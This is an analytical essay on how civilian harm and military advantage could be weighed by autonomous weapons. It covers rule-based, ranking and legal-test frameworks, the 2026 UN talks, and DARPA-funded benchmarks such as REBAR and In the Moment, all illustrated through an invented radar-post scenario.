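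Justifying an attack also requires reasons that a critic can examine. If a survivor of the air strike asked why the force had killed eight people, the commander would have to explain why the post had to be destroyed and why the assault was too much to ask of the soldiers. A good score on weights fitted to a survey would not answer the question. The Metric of Evil produces results without explanations, and Reed and Jones worry that some users will trust it uncritically. Reed and colleagues warn that someone could manipulate the weights to justify a questionable plan.

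If a model could reliably predict which strikes military lawyers would object to, a commander could use it before an attack to decide when to consult a lawyer. The lawyer could then ask who lives in the targeted house and whether the force could strike on market day instead, when fewer people would be at home.

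## Rules, rankings and recorded reasons in place of weights

A program can help a commander without giving each course of action a single score. It can reject plans that break a rule, rank the rest as far as agreed priorities allow, and record the comparisons that a person has to settle. These methods avoid weights fitted to surveys, but each still needs someone to judge how much harm a military gain can justify.

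### Mission rules in a formal language

A robot's orders can include constraints as well as goals. *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2022) describes a system for writing such orders, which draws on two decades of research and sea trials with underwater robots. Brutzman and Blais, of the US Naval Postgraduate School, modelled the software on a warship's crew. The lowest level carries out single commands, such as turning the rudder. The middle level runs routine tasks, such as searching an area, and the top level does the captain's job and applies most of the ethical rules.

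At that level, a mission is a chart of goals connected by arrows. A robot leaves a goal when it succeeds, when it fails beyond recovery, or when it recognises that continuing would break a constraint. Suppose a drone is ordered to find a radar post, check the house next door and then strike the post. If its camera breaks during the check, the drone follows the failure arrow and returns home. If the camera shows people in the house, the drone follows the constraint arrow to a different goal, such as asking the commander what to do.

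The researchers translate the chart into OWL, a language for defining categories and the relations between them. A program can then prove that the vehicle can carry out every goal and that no route through the chart breaks a constraint, whereas a trial run tests only one route. They prefer this to training a robot with numerical rewards, because the reward for finishing a mission could outweigh the reward for behaving ethically.

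The proofs hold only if the robot can tell when it is about to break a rule, which Brutzman and colleagues assume. A drone that never strikes when it detects civilians can still kill people in a cellar its camera cannot see. OWL's treatment of missing information can also mislead. If every strike must have an approving officer and the mission file lists none, the program may infer that some unnamed officer exists, even though the staff would want an error message. The researchers are exploring another language to avoid such problems.

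They also assume that whoever wrote the mission plan has already resolved any conflict between priorities. The chart can therefore record a commander's choice of the ground assault over the air strike, but it doesn't help the commander make that choice.

### Strict priority

Lexical priority can resolve such conflicts without weights by counting a lower value only when the higher ones are tied. Alphabetical order works the same way, since the second letter matters only if the first letters match. The three values at the radar post (civilians' lives, soldiers' lives and the mission to destroy the post) can be put in six orders. C wins under three of them, B under two and A under one. If civilians' lives come first, C wins because it is the only plan that kills no civilians. If the mission comes first and civilians' lives second, A wins.

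The method fails when a tiny gain in the top value overrides everything else. Under the order that selects A, an assault that killed 600 soldiers and one civilian would rank above a strike that killed two civilians and no soldiers. Forecasts make the problem worse, because two plans rarely have exactly the same number of expected civilian deaths. If the staff expects 1.00 civilian deaths from one plan and 1.01 from another, that difference decides the choice, however many soldiers each plan would kill.

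Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, reports a similar difficulty in population ethics, which compares possible populations. Among the troubling conclusions that a ranking of populations may imply, the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius lists "extreme priority", where no number of excellent new lives could make up for making one person's barely worthwhile life slightly worse.

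A programmer might try to repair lexical priority by treating small differences as ties. Suppose three plans would all destroy the post, and the program treats two plans as tied on civilian deaths if the numbers differ by no more than one. It then chooses the tied plan that would kill fewer soldiers.

| Plan | Civilians expected dead | Soldiers expected dead |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 6 |
| F | 2 | 3 |
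| G | 3 | 0 |

F beats A and G beats F, because in each pair the civilian deaths count as tied and fewer soldiers die under the winning plan. But A beats G, because G kills two more civilians. A staff that compared the plans in pairs could end up with any of the three, depending on which pair it compared first. Lexical priority is therefore safer for rules that a plan either keeps or breaks, such as the ban on deliberately attacking civilians, than for harms that come in degrees.

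### Rankings with gaps

A complete ranking puts any two outcomes in order or ranks them equal, while a partial ranking leaves some pairs unranked. Eckersley argues that systems making high-stakes decisions about lives, including autonomous weapons, should not use complete rankings. Arrhenius proved that every complete ranking of populations leads to at least one conclusion that most people find unacceptable. The proof uses principles that together require each population in a series to be better than the next, and the last to be better than the first.

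Those theorems concern how many people should exist and how well they should live, which is not what a commander is deciding. Eckersley expects similar trouble wherever aims compete, but the theorems do not prove that. The reasoning about circles does apply to the radar post, however. Suppose a programmer collects three judgments from different officers:

- A-plus, the assault with better smoke cover, is better than A.
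- A is at least as good as B.
- B is at least as good as A-plus.

No ranking fits all three. The programmer might mark only the last comparison as uncertain, but the first two imply that A-plus is better than B, so that comparison would not be uncertain. Eckersley proves that at least two comparisons in any such circle must be uncertain. Nobody doubts that A-plus is better than A, so both comparisons with B must be uncertain. The small-improvement argument leads to the same pattern.

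Given the four original plans, a program with a partial ranking would drop D and return A, B and C. Eckersley lists several things the program could do next and thinks none of them ideal. At the radar post, doing nothing amounts to choosing C. Treating the three plans as equally good implies that A-plus beats B, which the officers dispute. A random choice would be hard to defend to the families of the dead. The program could also look for a better plan, such as a strike on market day, or ask a person. Doing both, in that order, seems best if there is time. If time may run out, the commander should decide beforehand what the program does when nobody answers.

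Eckersley also suggests giving probabilities to rankings, so that a program might assign a 70 per cent probability to plan A being better than plan B. This makes sense if one plan is better and nobody knows which, but not if the two are on a par, because then there is no unknown fact about which is better.

Programmers can also lose information about gaps when they collect people's judgments. According to Eckersley, in 2019 systems that learned from human choices treated "I can't say" either as no information or as a sign that the options were nearly equal. The person may also be torn between aims that cannot be traded against each other. A program that treats this as a near tie will learn an exchange rate that the person does not accept.

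### Comparisons and arguments without numbers

Partial rankings can also draw on judgments of size. The legal theorist Giovanni Sartor argued in *The Logic of Proportionality* (2013) that people can reason about quantities without assigning numbers to them. An officer can judge that one harm is greater than another, or that a gain is slight, without having a unit to measure harm or gain.

A program could use such judgments to extend past rulings to new cases. Suppose a court has ruled that four civilian deaths were excessive for a radar post that the enemy could replace within a day. Eight deaths for an equally replaceable post must then be excessive too, and so must four deaths for a less useful one. If the new target is more valuable and the harm is also greater, the ruling does not settle the case, and someone has to judge which difference matters more. As long as the rulings are consistent,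 each one leaves fewer cases in dispute without requiring an exchange rate. If two rulings conflict, the program should report this and leave a lawyer to resolve it.

The computer scientist Trevor Bench-Capon proposed another method in *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (2003). The method labels each argument with the value it promotes, and each audience ranks the values in its own order. When one argument attacks another, the attack succeeds unless the audience ranks the attacked argument's value higher.

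At the radar post, one argument supports the air strike because the strike spares six soldiers, and another supports the ground assault because the assault spares seven civilians. Each argument attacks the other, since the commander will carry out only one plan. An officer who ranks civilians' lives above soldiers' accepts the argument for the assault, and an officer with the opposite ranking accepts the argument for the strike. Facts take precedence over values for every audience, so if a scout confirms that the house is empty, the argument for the assault fails under either ranking.

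Katie Atkinson and Bench-Capon later set out a standard pattern for arguments about what to do. The person arguing claims that, in given circumstances, someone should take an action because its result would achieve a goal and so promote a value. A critic can challenge each part of this claim. For example, asking whether another action would achieve the same goal with less harm is enough to defeat the case for D.

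These models show where people disagree, but they barely represent amounts. Zurek, Kwik and van Engers (2023) point out in *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law* that values in such models are either present or absent, or at most promoted, demoted or unaffected. An audience that ranks civilians first will therefore prefer sparing one civilian to sparing 600 soldiers, which is the same failure as in lexical priority.

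### A targeting framework built on legal tests

Zurek and colleagues instead score how far each attack satisfies a value. Their framework, a design for software that would keep an autonomous weapon within the law, follows NATO's six-step targeting process. Officers analyse their goals, identify targets, compare weapons, assign one, carry out the attack and assess the result. The proportionality test belongs in the third step, when officers know which weapon they might use, and they repeat it until the attack begins in case the facts change.

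The first half of the program prepares the information that the legal tests need:

1. It uses intelligence reports to list the available attacks, each a combination of target, weapon and method of delivery.
2. It removes attacks aimed at people or objects that the law protects.
3. It predicts the possible results of each remaining attack and their probabilities.
4. It scores each result for military advantage and for the welfare of civilians, including their property.
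5. It multiplies each score by the probability of the result and adds the products to give an expected score.

Each main value can combine narrower ones. Military advantage, for instance, might include ground gained and disruption of the enemy's activity.

The second half applies five tests. One rejects a target if another offers the same advantage with less civilian harm. The others test whether the harm is proportionate, whether the attack does the least harm for its advantage, whether it meets the commander's goals, and whether it uses only weapons that treaties allow. The program ranks the attacks that pass all five tests by military advantage. If none passes, it recommends no attack.

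The proportionality test is clearest in an earlier paper. As Kwik, Zurek and van Engers write it in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, an attack passes if

IH / MA ≤ p

where IH is incidental harm to civilians, MA is military advantage and p is the highest acceptable ratio. The 2023 article prints a different formula, under which an attack could fail because it offered more advantage for the same harm. That is probably a mistake.

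Suppose the staff assigns an advantage of 10 to destroying the radar post, counts each civilian death as 1, and sets p at 1.

| Attack | Advantage | Harm | Harm ÷ advantage | Proportionate? | Least harm for its advantage? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | yes | yes |
| B | 10 | 8 | 0.8 | yes | no |
| D | 10 | 12 | 1.2 | no | no |

Only A passes, and it would still pass if the assault killed 600 soldiers, because neither main value covers the force's own losses. The framework allows the commander to add a goal of losing no more than three soldiers, but then A fails too. B has already failed because A does less harm, so the program recommends no attack. A lawyer might find this too strict, since the law requires only feasible precautions, and an assault the commander has good reason to reject may not be feasible. A designer could fix this by applying the commander's goals first,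 then looking for the least harmful attack among those left.

The ratio also contains an exchange rate. If p is 1 and the advantage is 10, the staff has decided that destroying the post justifies up to ten civilian deaths. Dividing harm by advantage makes sense only if both are on ratio scales, but an officer's grade from 1 to 10 would only be ordinal.

Expected scores can obscure a small chance of disaster. A 1 per cent chance of killing 800 people has the same expected harm as the certain deaths of eight, and if the designers set the program to ignore results that unlikely, it would leave out the 800 possible deaths altogether. A later paper, *Values, Proportionality, and Uncertainty in Military Autonomous Devices* (2024), considers how to combine the uncertainty of an attack with the evaluation of its results.

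People have to supply the parts of the framework that depend on values:

- The commander sets the goals, as minimum levels for chosen values.
- Somebody chooses the proportionality limit, p.
- Experts write formulas that score advantage and harm, or label many examples from which a program learns to score them.
- Lawyers identify forbidden weapons and uses.
- The commander decides which tests to delegate and remains legally responsible for the attack.

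Zurek and colleagues want the legal tests to be explicit so that investigators can check them, but would accept less transparent methods for the scoring. They reason that commanders cannot explain exactly how much weight they give each death either. But an investigator who sees that 8 divided by 10 is less than 1 learns little without knowing why the post scored 10. Zurek and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring is the most controversial part of their design, and leave open whether the people who wrote the formulas or labelled the examples have "human control" over the weapon.

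### Preset harm limits for types of target

Commanders could make these judgments before they send out a weapon. Zając (2023), in *AWS compliance with the ethical principle of proportionality*, divides the proportionality judgment into three parts: estimating the harm, estimating the advantage, and deciding whether the harm is excessive. In Zając's view, software can estimate the harm, while people do the other two parts hours or even days ahead. The weapon then attacks only if its estimate of the harm is below the limit people have set.

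Zając proposes three ways to use autonomous weapons on this basis. A commander could send them only where there are no civilians, as in most fighting at sea and in the air. For a named target, such as a bridge, a commander could set a limit for that attack. In a long war of attrition, commanders could also set "price tags" for whole classes of target, deciding every few days how many civilian deaths they would accept for destroying a tank or a supply truck in a given sector. Unlike the US cutoff values, which determined who could approve a strike, a price tag would itself be a judgment about what is excessive.

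A weapon cannot detect that a particular tank is blocking a road needed for tomorrow's offensive, so Zając would have it count only the general benefit of destroying any tank. This should make it more cautious than a human crew. Each judgment would also expire, because while a railway line will probably matter as much tomorrow as today, a building at the centre of the enemy's defence may have no military value within an hour.

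Wagner, whom Zając quotes, objects that nobody can know in advance what destroying a radar installation will be worth at a particular moment. Zając accepts this for judgments made outside a particular war or battle, but not for those made a few hours ahead. Otherwise, he argues, armies could not use artillery or torpedoes, which take time to reach their targets. That comparison supports a delay of minutes better than one of days. It is also imperfect because a gunner chooses a target before firing, whereas a weapon sent to hunt radar posts may find one that nobody on the staff knew about.

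The lawyer Louise Doswald-Beck objects that nobody can say a factory is worth a certain number of civilians. Zając agrees that no exact figure exists, but thinks reasonable people can usually agree that killing 100 civilians to destroy a tank is excessive and that killing one is not. But a program needs a single number, and people dispute most numbers between one and 100. If the commander sets the limit for a radar post at one, which few people dispute, the weapon will not carry out course B. If the commander sets it at eight, the weapon will carry out the strike, but people who reject that figure can raise the same objection as Doswald-Beck.

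Amoroso fears that putting numerical values on lives would turn a moral assessment into arithmetic. He adds that a fixed limit does not account for differences between groups of civilians, such as children, or for indirect harm, such as deaths after a power cut. Zając rejects the idea that some civilians' lives are worth more than others', and would have staff mark power stations and waterworks on the weapon's map. Zając answers the charge that using a formula is inhuman by pointing to doctors, who use agreed rules to decide who gets treatment in an emergency. But those rules distribute help, and anyone may one day benefit from them, while a civilian beside the radar post may get nothing from a rule that permits the strike.

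Even with a careful limit, a weapon may kill a civilian to destroy an abandoned tank that it mistakes for a working one. Zając answers that people make this mistake too, and that commanders should allow for it when they set the limit. The harm that price tags permit also adds up across attacks, as it does with casualty thresholds, so commanders would need a second limit for the whole sector.

### A record of the radar-post decision

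A machine-usable form can leave the choice of plan to a person and record what the rules settled, what they left open and why the person chose as they did. The following record adds one invented detail, intelligence that the next rockets will probably hit a crowded shelter.

| Entry | Radar post |
|---|---|
| Options | A: post destroyed, 6 soldiers and 1 civilian dead. B: post destroyed, 8 civilians dead. C: post stays in action, nobody dies in the operation. D: post destroyed, 12 civilians dead. |
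| Excluded by rule | D, because B destroys the same post and kills four fewer civilians. |
| Rejected by judgment | C, because the next rockets will probably hit a crowded shelter. |
| Unresolved comparison | A spares seven civilians whom B would kill, and B spares six soldiers whom A would lose. |
| Choice | A |
| Reason | The commander would not bomb the house if the force's own citizens lived there, and thinks the town's safety justifies the risk to the soldiers. |
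| Decided by | The commander, before giving the order |
| Reopen if | The house empties, the enemy withdraws, or the staff finds a less harmful plan. |

A program can fill in the forecasts and exclude D. It can hold the order until someone gives a reason, and alert the staff if a condition for reopening the decision is met. The entries for C and A have to come from a person. Keeping them separate from the entry for D prevents a contested judgment from looking like the result of a rule.

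Critics can challenge the record even though it contains no exchange rate. Someone who shares Kasher and Yadlin's order of priorities could accept every forecast and still reject the recorded reason. The families of the six soldiers would also know which claim they were disputing.

Officers could invent a reason after the attack, but a fixed time stamp would prevent this. They could also write "military necessity" in every record, which reviewers could detect by comparing records. If a commander rejects the strike here to spare the civilians and orders a similar one next week, the commander should record how the second case differs from the first.

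### The argument that machines cannot judge

Some critics think no machine could make the judgment that this record leaves to the commander. One version of their argument has two premises:

1. Weighing civilian harm against military advantage is a qualitative judgment.
2. Machines handle only quantities.
3. Therefore machines cannot weigh civilian harm against military advantage.

Zurek and colleagues nearly accept the second premise. They observe that a human commander need not quantify advantage or harm, but hold that an AI model needs a "quantifiable representation" of both.

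The argument fails on either reading of its second premise. If the premise means only that digital computers store everything as numbers, it is true but does not support the conclusion, because those numbers need not be amounts of anything. A computer commonly stores the letter A as 65 and B as 66, but this does not mean that B is worth more. If the premise means that machines can represent values only as amounts, it is false. Brutzman's mission charts, partial rankings and Bench-Capon's arguments all run on computers, and none of them needs a figure for what a life is worth.

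The first premise is also only partly true, because twelve deaths are more than eight and any sound judgment about the strike has to take that into account.

Refuting this argument does not show that machines judge well. Zając thought in 2023 that no software short of human-level intelligence could decide what is excessive, because the decision requires a detailed understanding of social and ethical life. That is a claim about ability, so better systems could disprove it, and AI has advanced greatly since then. But even a very capable program has only the information from its sensors and files. If nobody has recorded that families shelter in the house on feast days, the program may treat it as empty. A human commander far from the post could make the same mistake, so both need good information and a way to find out what is missing.

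Another objection is that a machine trained on people's verdicts would imitate moral reasoning without grasping what a death means. If the machine reliably refused excessive strikes, the people it spared would have little reason to care whether it understood why. Understanding matters more when a case differs from the training examples, because imitation may fail there without warning. It also matters to survivors, who may want an answer from someone who understood what they would lose.

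The objection from responsibility applies however well machines perform. Brutzman and colleagues hold that only human beings can take moral responsibility, so people must be able to trace any robot's failure to a particular person. They add that a person can be liable only for results that he or she could reasonably have foreseen. A commander who cannot predict roughly what a weapon will do is therefore in a poor position to take responsibility for the results, even if the weapon usually performs well. This is a reason to limit where and for how long a weapon operates, but it does not by itself require a person to approve every shot.

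### Who would delegate, and how much

Supporters of limited delegation want people to set the rules and machines to apply them. Zając would allow autonomous weapons to estimate harm and compare it with a limit set by people, but not to make strategic judgments. Brutzman and colleagues would let robots carry out missions that people have written and checked, and a constraint in the mission can require the robot to consult a commander before using lethal force. Zurek and colleagues leave the choice to the armed forces, which could delegate one test and keep the others.

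Opponents doubt that such limits will hold. Zurek and colleagues list several concerns, including that autonomous weapons may make wars easier to start, leave nobody clearly responsible, and dehumanise the people they kill. A better proportionality test would not address the first concern, because a state that risks fewer soldiers may fight more often even if each attack is lawful.

Many people on both sides say they support "meaningful human control", but they mean different things by it. Some think a person must take part in every decision to use force. Others think people need only be meaningfully involved until they activate the weapon. A value set on Monday for tanks that the weapon finds on Wednesday could satisfy the second definition but not the first. Even under the second definition, the commander would have to know how reliable the weapon was and roughly what it would do.

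### The UN talks in late 2026

Countries have discussed lethal autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. In 2023 they told a group of government experts to draft elements of a possible agreement without deciding whether it would be binding. More than 70 states now regard the draft as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). In early September 2026, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text that defines these weapons, as Geo News reported in *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

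Many countries supported going further. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject on 29 October. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft treaty in 2027. Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador, proposed concluding the talks by 2028.

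The member states met in Geneva from 16 November to decide. During the conference, the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) urged them to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. The United States favoured voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one, but the convention works by consensus, so one country can block a decision.

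Much of the final dispute was about which verb would describe the experts' task. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Løvold, whose newsletter belongs to the advocacy group Lex International, describes the last night. Under the draft at about two in the morning, the experts would "negotiate" an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected, and by half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the references to prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

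On 21 November the conference gave the experts until 2028 to produce a text but did not decide whether it will be binding. Switzerland, which presided, called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate binding rules. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted treaty negotiations to begin by the end of 2026, as ABC News noted in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Meanwhile, existing humanitarian law still applies. A commander who sent an autonomous weapon to the radar post would still have to judge whether eight civilian deaths were excessive, and no treaty on autonomous weapons specifies how much of that judgment a machine may make.

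## Testing how machines make these trade-offs

An army that lets a program make part of these judgments will want to test it first. Engineers usually compare a program's answers with the correct ones. They can do that when the choice is between B and D, because D is plainly worse. But experts disagree about whether A is better than B, so engineers have no correct answer to use for that comparison. Matt Turek, then manager of In the Moment, raised this problem when DARPA (2022) announced the programme, saying that conventional AI evaluation relies on people agreeing about the right outcome. Researchers have therefore looked for other things to measure.

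### ASIMOV's plan to measure ethical difficulty

In January 2024 DARPA announced another programme, ASIMOV, which aims to quantify how ethically difficult a task is and how ready an autonomous weapon is to perform it. The name stands for Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values. DARPA's programme page, *ASIMOV*, defines military operational values as the principles, standards or qualities that guide military personnel during operations. ASIMOV pays for tests and does not build weapons.

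DARPA's call for proposals, *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), starts from the Defense Department's five principles for AI: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Contractors break each principle into things they can observe in a test, then report the results as autonomy readiness levels, modelled on the scale engineers use to describe how close a technology is to practical use.

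The programme uses "reference" to mean a set of criteria for one class of machine, here autonomous weapons. An "instance" is a scenario, and an "approach" is the software being tested. In the radar post case, the instance would include the post, the house and the people nearby, and the approach would be the program that recommends a course of action.

DARPA planned two phases of 12 months each. Contractors would first build their tests and try them on simpler scenarios. They would then add harder ones, such as an enemy who deceives the weapon, or orders that create dilemmas under the law of war. The benchmarks themselves have to meet two numerical targets:

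- Coverage is the share of scenarios that the benchmark can measure. The target is 80 per cent in the first phase and 95 per cent in the second.
- Repeatability is the share of slightly varied trials in which the benchmark gives the correct level. The target rises from 68 to 95 per cent.

Meeting the second target would not show that a benchmark measures ethics. In DARPA's example, 30 of 50 similar scenarios receive the same score, so repeatability is 60 per cent. By that calculation, a benchmark that gave every weapon the same score would be perfectly repeatable. The definition refers to the "correct" level, so somebody has to know which level that is. DARPA also suggests that testers may one day count ethical "false positives" and "false negatives", as they count errors in recognising objects. Recommending D would be an error, but testers would have to settle the dispute between A and B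 before they could classify a recommendation of either.

By December 2024, DARPA (2024) had awarded seven contracts. The recipients included Lockheed Martin, the software company Kitware and the University of New South Wales, which is working with Arizona State University (ASU News, *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness*). The programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, said that "we don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible". DARPA promised to make the work public. A contractor that started in late 2024 and completed both phases would finish around the end of 2026.

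One DARPA-funded benchmark is already public. *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, May 2026) describes a way to score autonomous systems in simulation. The researchers thank DARPA without naming ASIMOV, but they use ASIMOV's five principles and readiness levels, and several of them work at Kitware.

### How REBAR calculates a score

A tester describes a mission in ordinary language, such as one involving one or two vehicles 20 to 40 metres away. A language model converts the description into settings for a simulator. Other software varies those settings, the machine carries out the mission in each version, and the simulator logs the machine's actions. The machine's score is based on four levels of increasingly specific criteria.

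| Level | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | 5 | Reliable |
| Key attributes | 43 | Object detection |
| Behaviours | 121 | Detecting objects that matter to the task |
| Observable results | 135 | Detecting a specific vehicle |

Each observable result has a difficulty from 0 to 100, which depends on the simulator's settings and not on the machine. For detecting vehicles, the settings are the time of day, rain, fog and the drone's altitude. Light rain might rate 20 and slightly thicker fog 30. The whole test is rated at the lowest of these difficulties, because Diller and colleagues think a machine that passes should be certified only for the least demanding condition it faced.

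This rule avoids giving a drone too much credit for passing a test, but it can make a failure look worse than it was. In the published table, a test in the thickest fog with no rain has a difficulty of 10, the same as a test at noon in clear weather, so a drone that failed in the fog would seem to have failed an easy test.

Each result is a pass or a fail. To pass the vehicle test, the machine must detect the vehicle in at least half the camera frames that show it. The score for a pass is the test's difficulty, adjusted slightly in some tests for how well the machine did. A fail gets no score. Each behaviour takes the lowest score among its passed results, and the attributes and principles take the lowest score from the level below. A separate confidence figure gives the share of results that the machine passed.

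Diller and colleagues work through an example with three results. The first two belong to one behaviour and the third to another, and both behaviours belong to the same attribute.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Result with difficulty 30 | passed | failed |
| Result with difficulty 80 | passed | passed |
| Result with difficulty 50 | passed | passed |
| First behaviour's score | 30 | 80 |
| Second behaviour's score | 50 | 50 |
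| Attribute's score | 30 | 50 |
| Confidence | 100% | about 66% |

The machine did worse in the second run, yet its score rose from 30 to 50, because failing the easiest test removed the lowest number from the calculation. If it had also failed the test with difficulty 50, its score would have risen to 80 and its confidence would have fallen to 33 per cent. Over the two runs, it averaged a score of 40 with 83 per cent confidence.

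Diller and colleagues chose this method to track successes and failures separately, and the failure does show up as a fall in confidence. But a manufacturer that advertised only the score could make a machine look more advanced because it failed easy tests.

The printed formula for confidence, which counts how many items one level down have a score, doesn't match the example. Both behaviours have a score in the second run, so under the formula the attribute's confidence would be 100 per cent and the failure would not show. The example counts the three underlying results instead, which is safer.

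The meaning of these numbers also depends on how they are calculated. Taking the lowest of several difficulty scores requires only a ranking, but averaging 30 and 50 assumes that the steps on the scale are equal. The confidence figure counts every failure equally, so missing a truck lowers it as much as marking a target beside a family. Users can change the tables that convert conditions into difficulty, so a score of 50 may not mean the same thing in two different armies.

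### The drone trial

Diller and colleagues tested REBAR on a simulated drone that searches an area for military equipment, such as a mobile radar, and reports what it finds. They generated 215 configurations by varying the direction of approach, how well the target was concealed, how many civilians were around and how close they were. The configurations produced 12 levels of difficulty. The published results cover five of the 43 attributes.

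The drone recognised civilians, enemy forces and other objects well, and it usually accomplished its mission. But confidence that it would avoid marking targets near bystanders was low, even in low-difficulty configurations. Diller and colleagues conclude that nobody should deploy it where bystanders are likely to be present.

Scoring the attributes separately helps locate the fault. The drone could identify bystanders but marked targets near them anyway, so a better camera would probably not have solved the problem.

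Keeping the scores separate also means nobody has to decide how many completed missions make up for endangering a bystander. Suppose one drone completes 90 per cent of its missions but holds back near bystanders only 20 per cent of the time, while another scores 55 per cent on both. Both average 55 per cent, but an army that plans to operate in a town has good reason to reject the first. If the second also endangers too many people, the army can reject both. Even with separate scores, an army may still have to choose between a drone that finds more radar posts and one that endangers fewer people.

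The trial tested whether the drone followed a rule against marking targets near bystanders, not whether it could weigh harm against advantage. A drone that marked the radar post while eight people slept next door might fail even if the strike was lawful. A drone that never marked anything near civilians would do well on this attribute, although holding back may be wrong when rockets are about to hit a shelter.

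### Whether weather and altitude measure ethical difficulty

REBAR's example difficulty table contains only conditions that make vehicles harder to see. A critic could say that the table presents visual difficulty as ethical difficulty. DARPA's call for proposals supports this criticism, because it says ASIMOV should measure how weapons reason about complex ethical situations, not how well they detect or classify objects.

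Visibility matters morally because an attacker has to verify the target, and fog makes it harder to tell a soldier from a farmer. A drone in fog must either look again and risk losing the target or act on weak evidence. DARPA lists weather among the things a test might observe. But a test of the drone's choice should record whether it holds back when it cannot see, and the vehicle test records only whether it detects the vehicle.

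Poor visibility and moral difficulty can also each occur without the other. The choice between A and B is still hard at noon on a clear day, even with every casualty forecast known, and D is still worse than B on a foggy night.

The drone trial used more relevant conditions because it varied the number of civilians and their distance from the target. But more civilians do not always make a decision harder. Almost anyone would call off the strike if 500 people were standing around the radar post, whereas competent officers may disagree if there are eight. Scoring difficulty by the number of civilians would therefore rate the easier decision as harder.

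Expert disagreement might be a better measure of difficulty. Testers could ask a panel of experts about each scenario and rate it as difficult when the answers divide evenly. This would find the hard cases, but testers would have no agreed answer for grading a machine on them.

### Matching a machine to a chosen medic

In the Moment compares a machine's decisions with those of a particular person, so it doesn't need an agreed answer. It began with medical triage, deciding which of several wounded people to treat first. The original plan was to start with small military units and then move on to mass-casualty events (DARPA, 2023). The second phase, which began in April 2025, extends the work to cybersecurity, according to Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*.

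Researchers give a medic a series of hard cases and use the answers to measure attributes such as how strongly the medic favours members of their own unit. In Kitware's system, a language model then scores each option on the same attributes, and a simple calculation selects the option whose scores are closest to the medic's. Suppose a medic scores 0.8 for favouring their own unit and 0.3 for considering whether patients are to blame for their injuries. If one option scores 0.9 and 0.4 and another scores 0.1 and 0.6, the system chooses the first.

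Changing the profile can change who receives treatment. In an example from *ALIGN* (2025), a thief has worse injuries than the person who tried to stop the theft. An unadjusted language model treats the thief first. After researchers set it to give high priority to moral desert, it treats the other person first because of that person's greater "moral merit". One dataset in *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) has six attributes with seven levels each, which gives 117,649 possible profiles, and software that can match so many gives no reason to prefer one of them.

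The programme judges success mainly by whether people trust the machine enough to delegate decisions to it. Early results were mixed. Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, report three studies. In the first, ten people made triage decisions that researchers scored on three attributes, including the priority given to mission success. Mission priority is the attribute closest to the choice at the radar post, but the later studies of trust did not use it.

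The second study tested 32 people, including military medics, emergency physicians and nurses. It measured how much they cared about saving the greatest number of lives and about patients' quality of life after treatment. A closer match between a person and a machine did not significantly predict trust on either attribute. In the third study, which used revised scenarios, a closer match significantly predicted trust for the number of lives but not for quality of life.

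Cohn and colleagues then developed a new way to score the attributes, and under this scoring a closer match predicted trust for both attributes. The new method may well be better, but they applied it to results they had already seen, so a new study would provide stronger evidence. They also estimated that an accurate profile requires 30 to 50 questions for each person and scenario. The second study used about 12 questions for each attribute, and the third used scenarios with only six.

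More recent slides from McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, report results from 64 military medical staff, most of them combat medics. The researchers measured four attributes:

- how much a person considers patients' moral responsibility for the situation
- how much they favour patients from their own unit
- how much they protect themselves from danger
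- whether they search for more patients or stay with the current ones

When participants had to choose between a machine adjusted to match a profile and an unadjusted one, they chose the adjusted machine 85 per cent of the time. This met the second phase's target, which was up from 60 per cent in the first. A closer match was only weakly correlated with higher trust, at about 0.22, so it accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in trust ratings. The two results are compatible because someone made to choose between two machines may consistently prefer one without trusting either very much.

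British researchers ran similar trials in October 2025 at two military sites. Participants assessed the decisions of an unseen "medic" and learned only afterwards that it was AI. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* (2026), from the UK defence ministry's research laboratory Dstl, describes the design but gives no results.

These studies can show whether a machine predicts what a particular person would do and whether that person would let it decide, but not whether the person is right. Under the First Geneva Convention, only urgent medical reasons justify treating one wounded soldier before another, so a machine that accurately copied a medic who treated lightly wounded comrades before a dying enemy would be repeating a violation of the law.

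The same applies at the radar post, where one program could perfectly match an officer who prefers B and another a colleague who prefers A. If both plans are permissible and nobody can reach the responsible commander, following that commander's priorities is a reasonable way to choose. But if the commander would accept 200 civilian deaths to save one soldier, a perfect match makes the machine more dangerous, so somebody has to decide which priorities are acceptable before matching begins.

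### Language models in simulated wars

Another way to test a machine is to let it make many decisions and look for ones that are clearly wrong. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises with three language models, GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1. In each simulation, one model played all six countries for 14 turns. Each country could take up to three actions a turn from a list of 30, which ranged from diplomatic messages to air strikes. Fifteen were strikes, five each on military, civilian and dual-use targets. Dual-use targets, such as bridges and power stations, serve both soldiers and civilians and may be lawful to attack.

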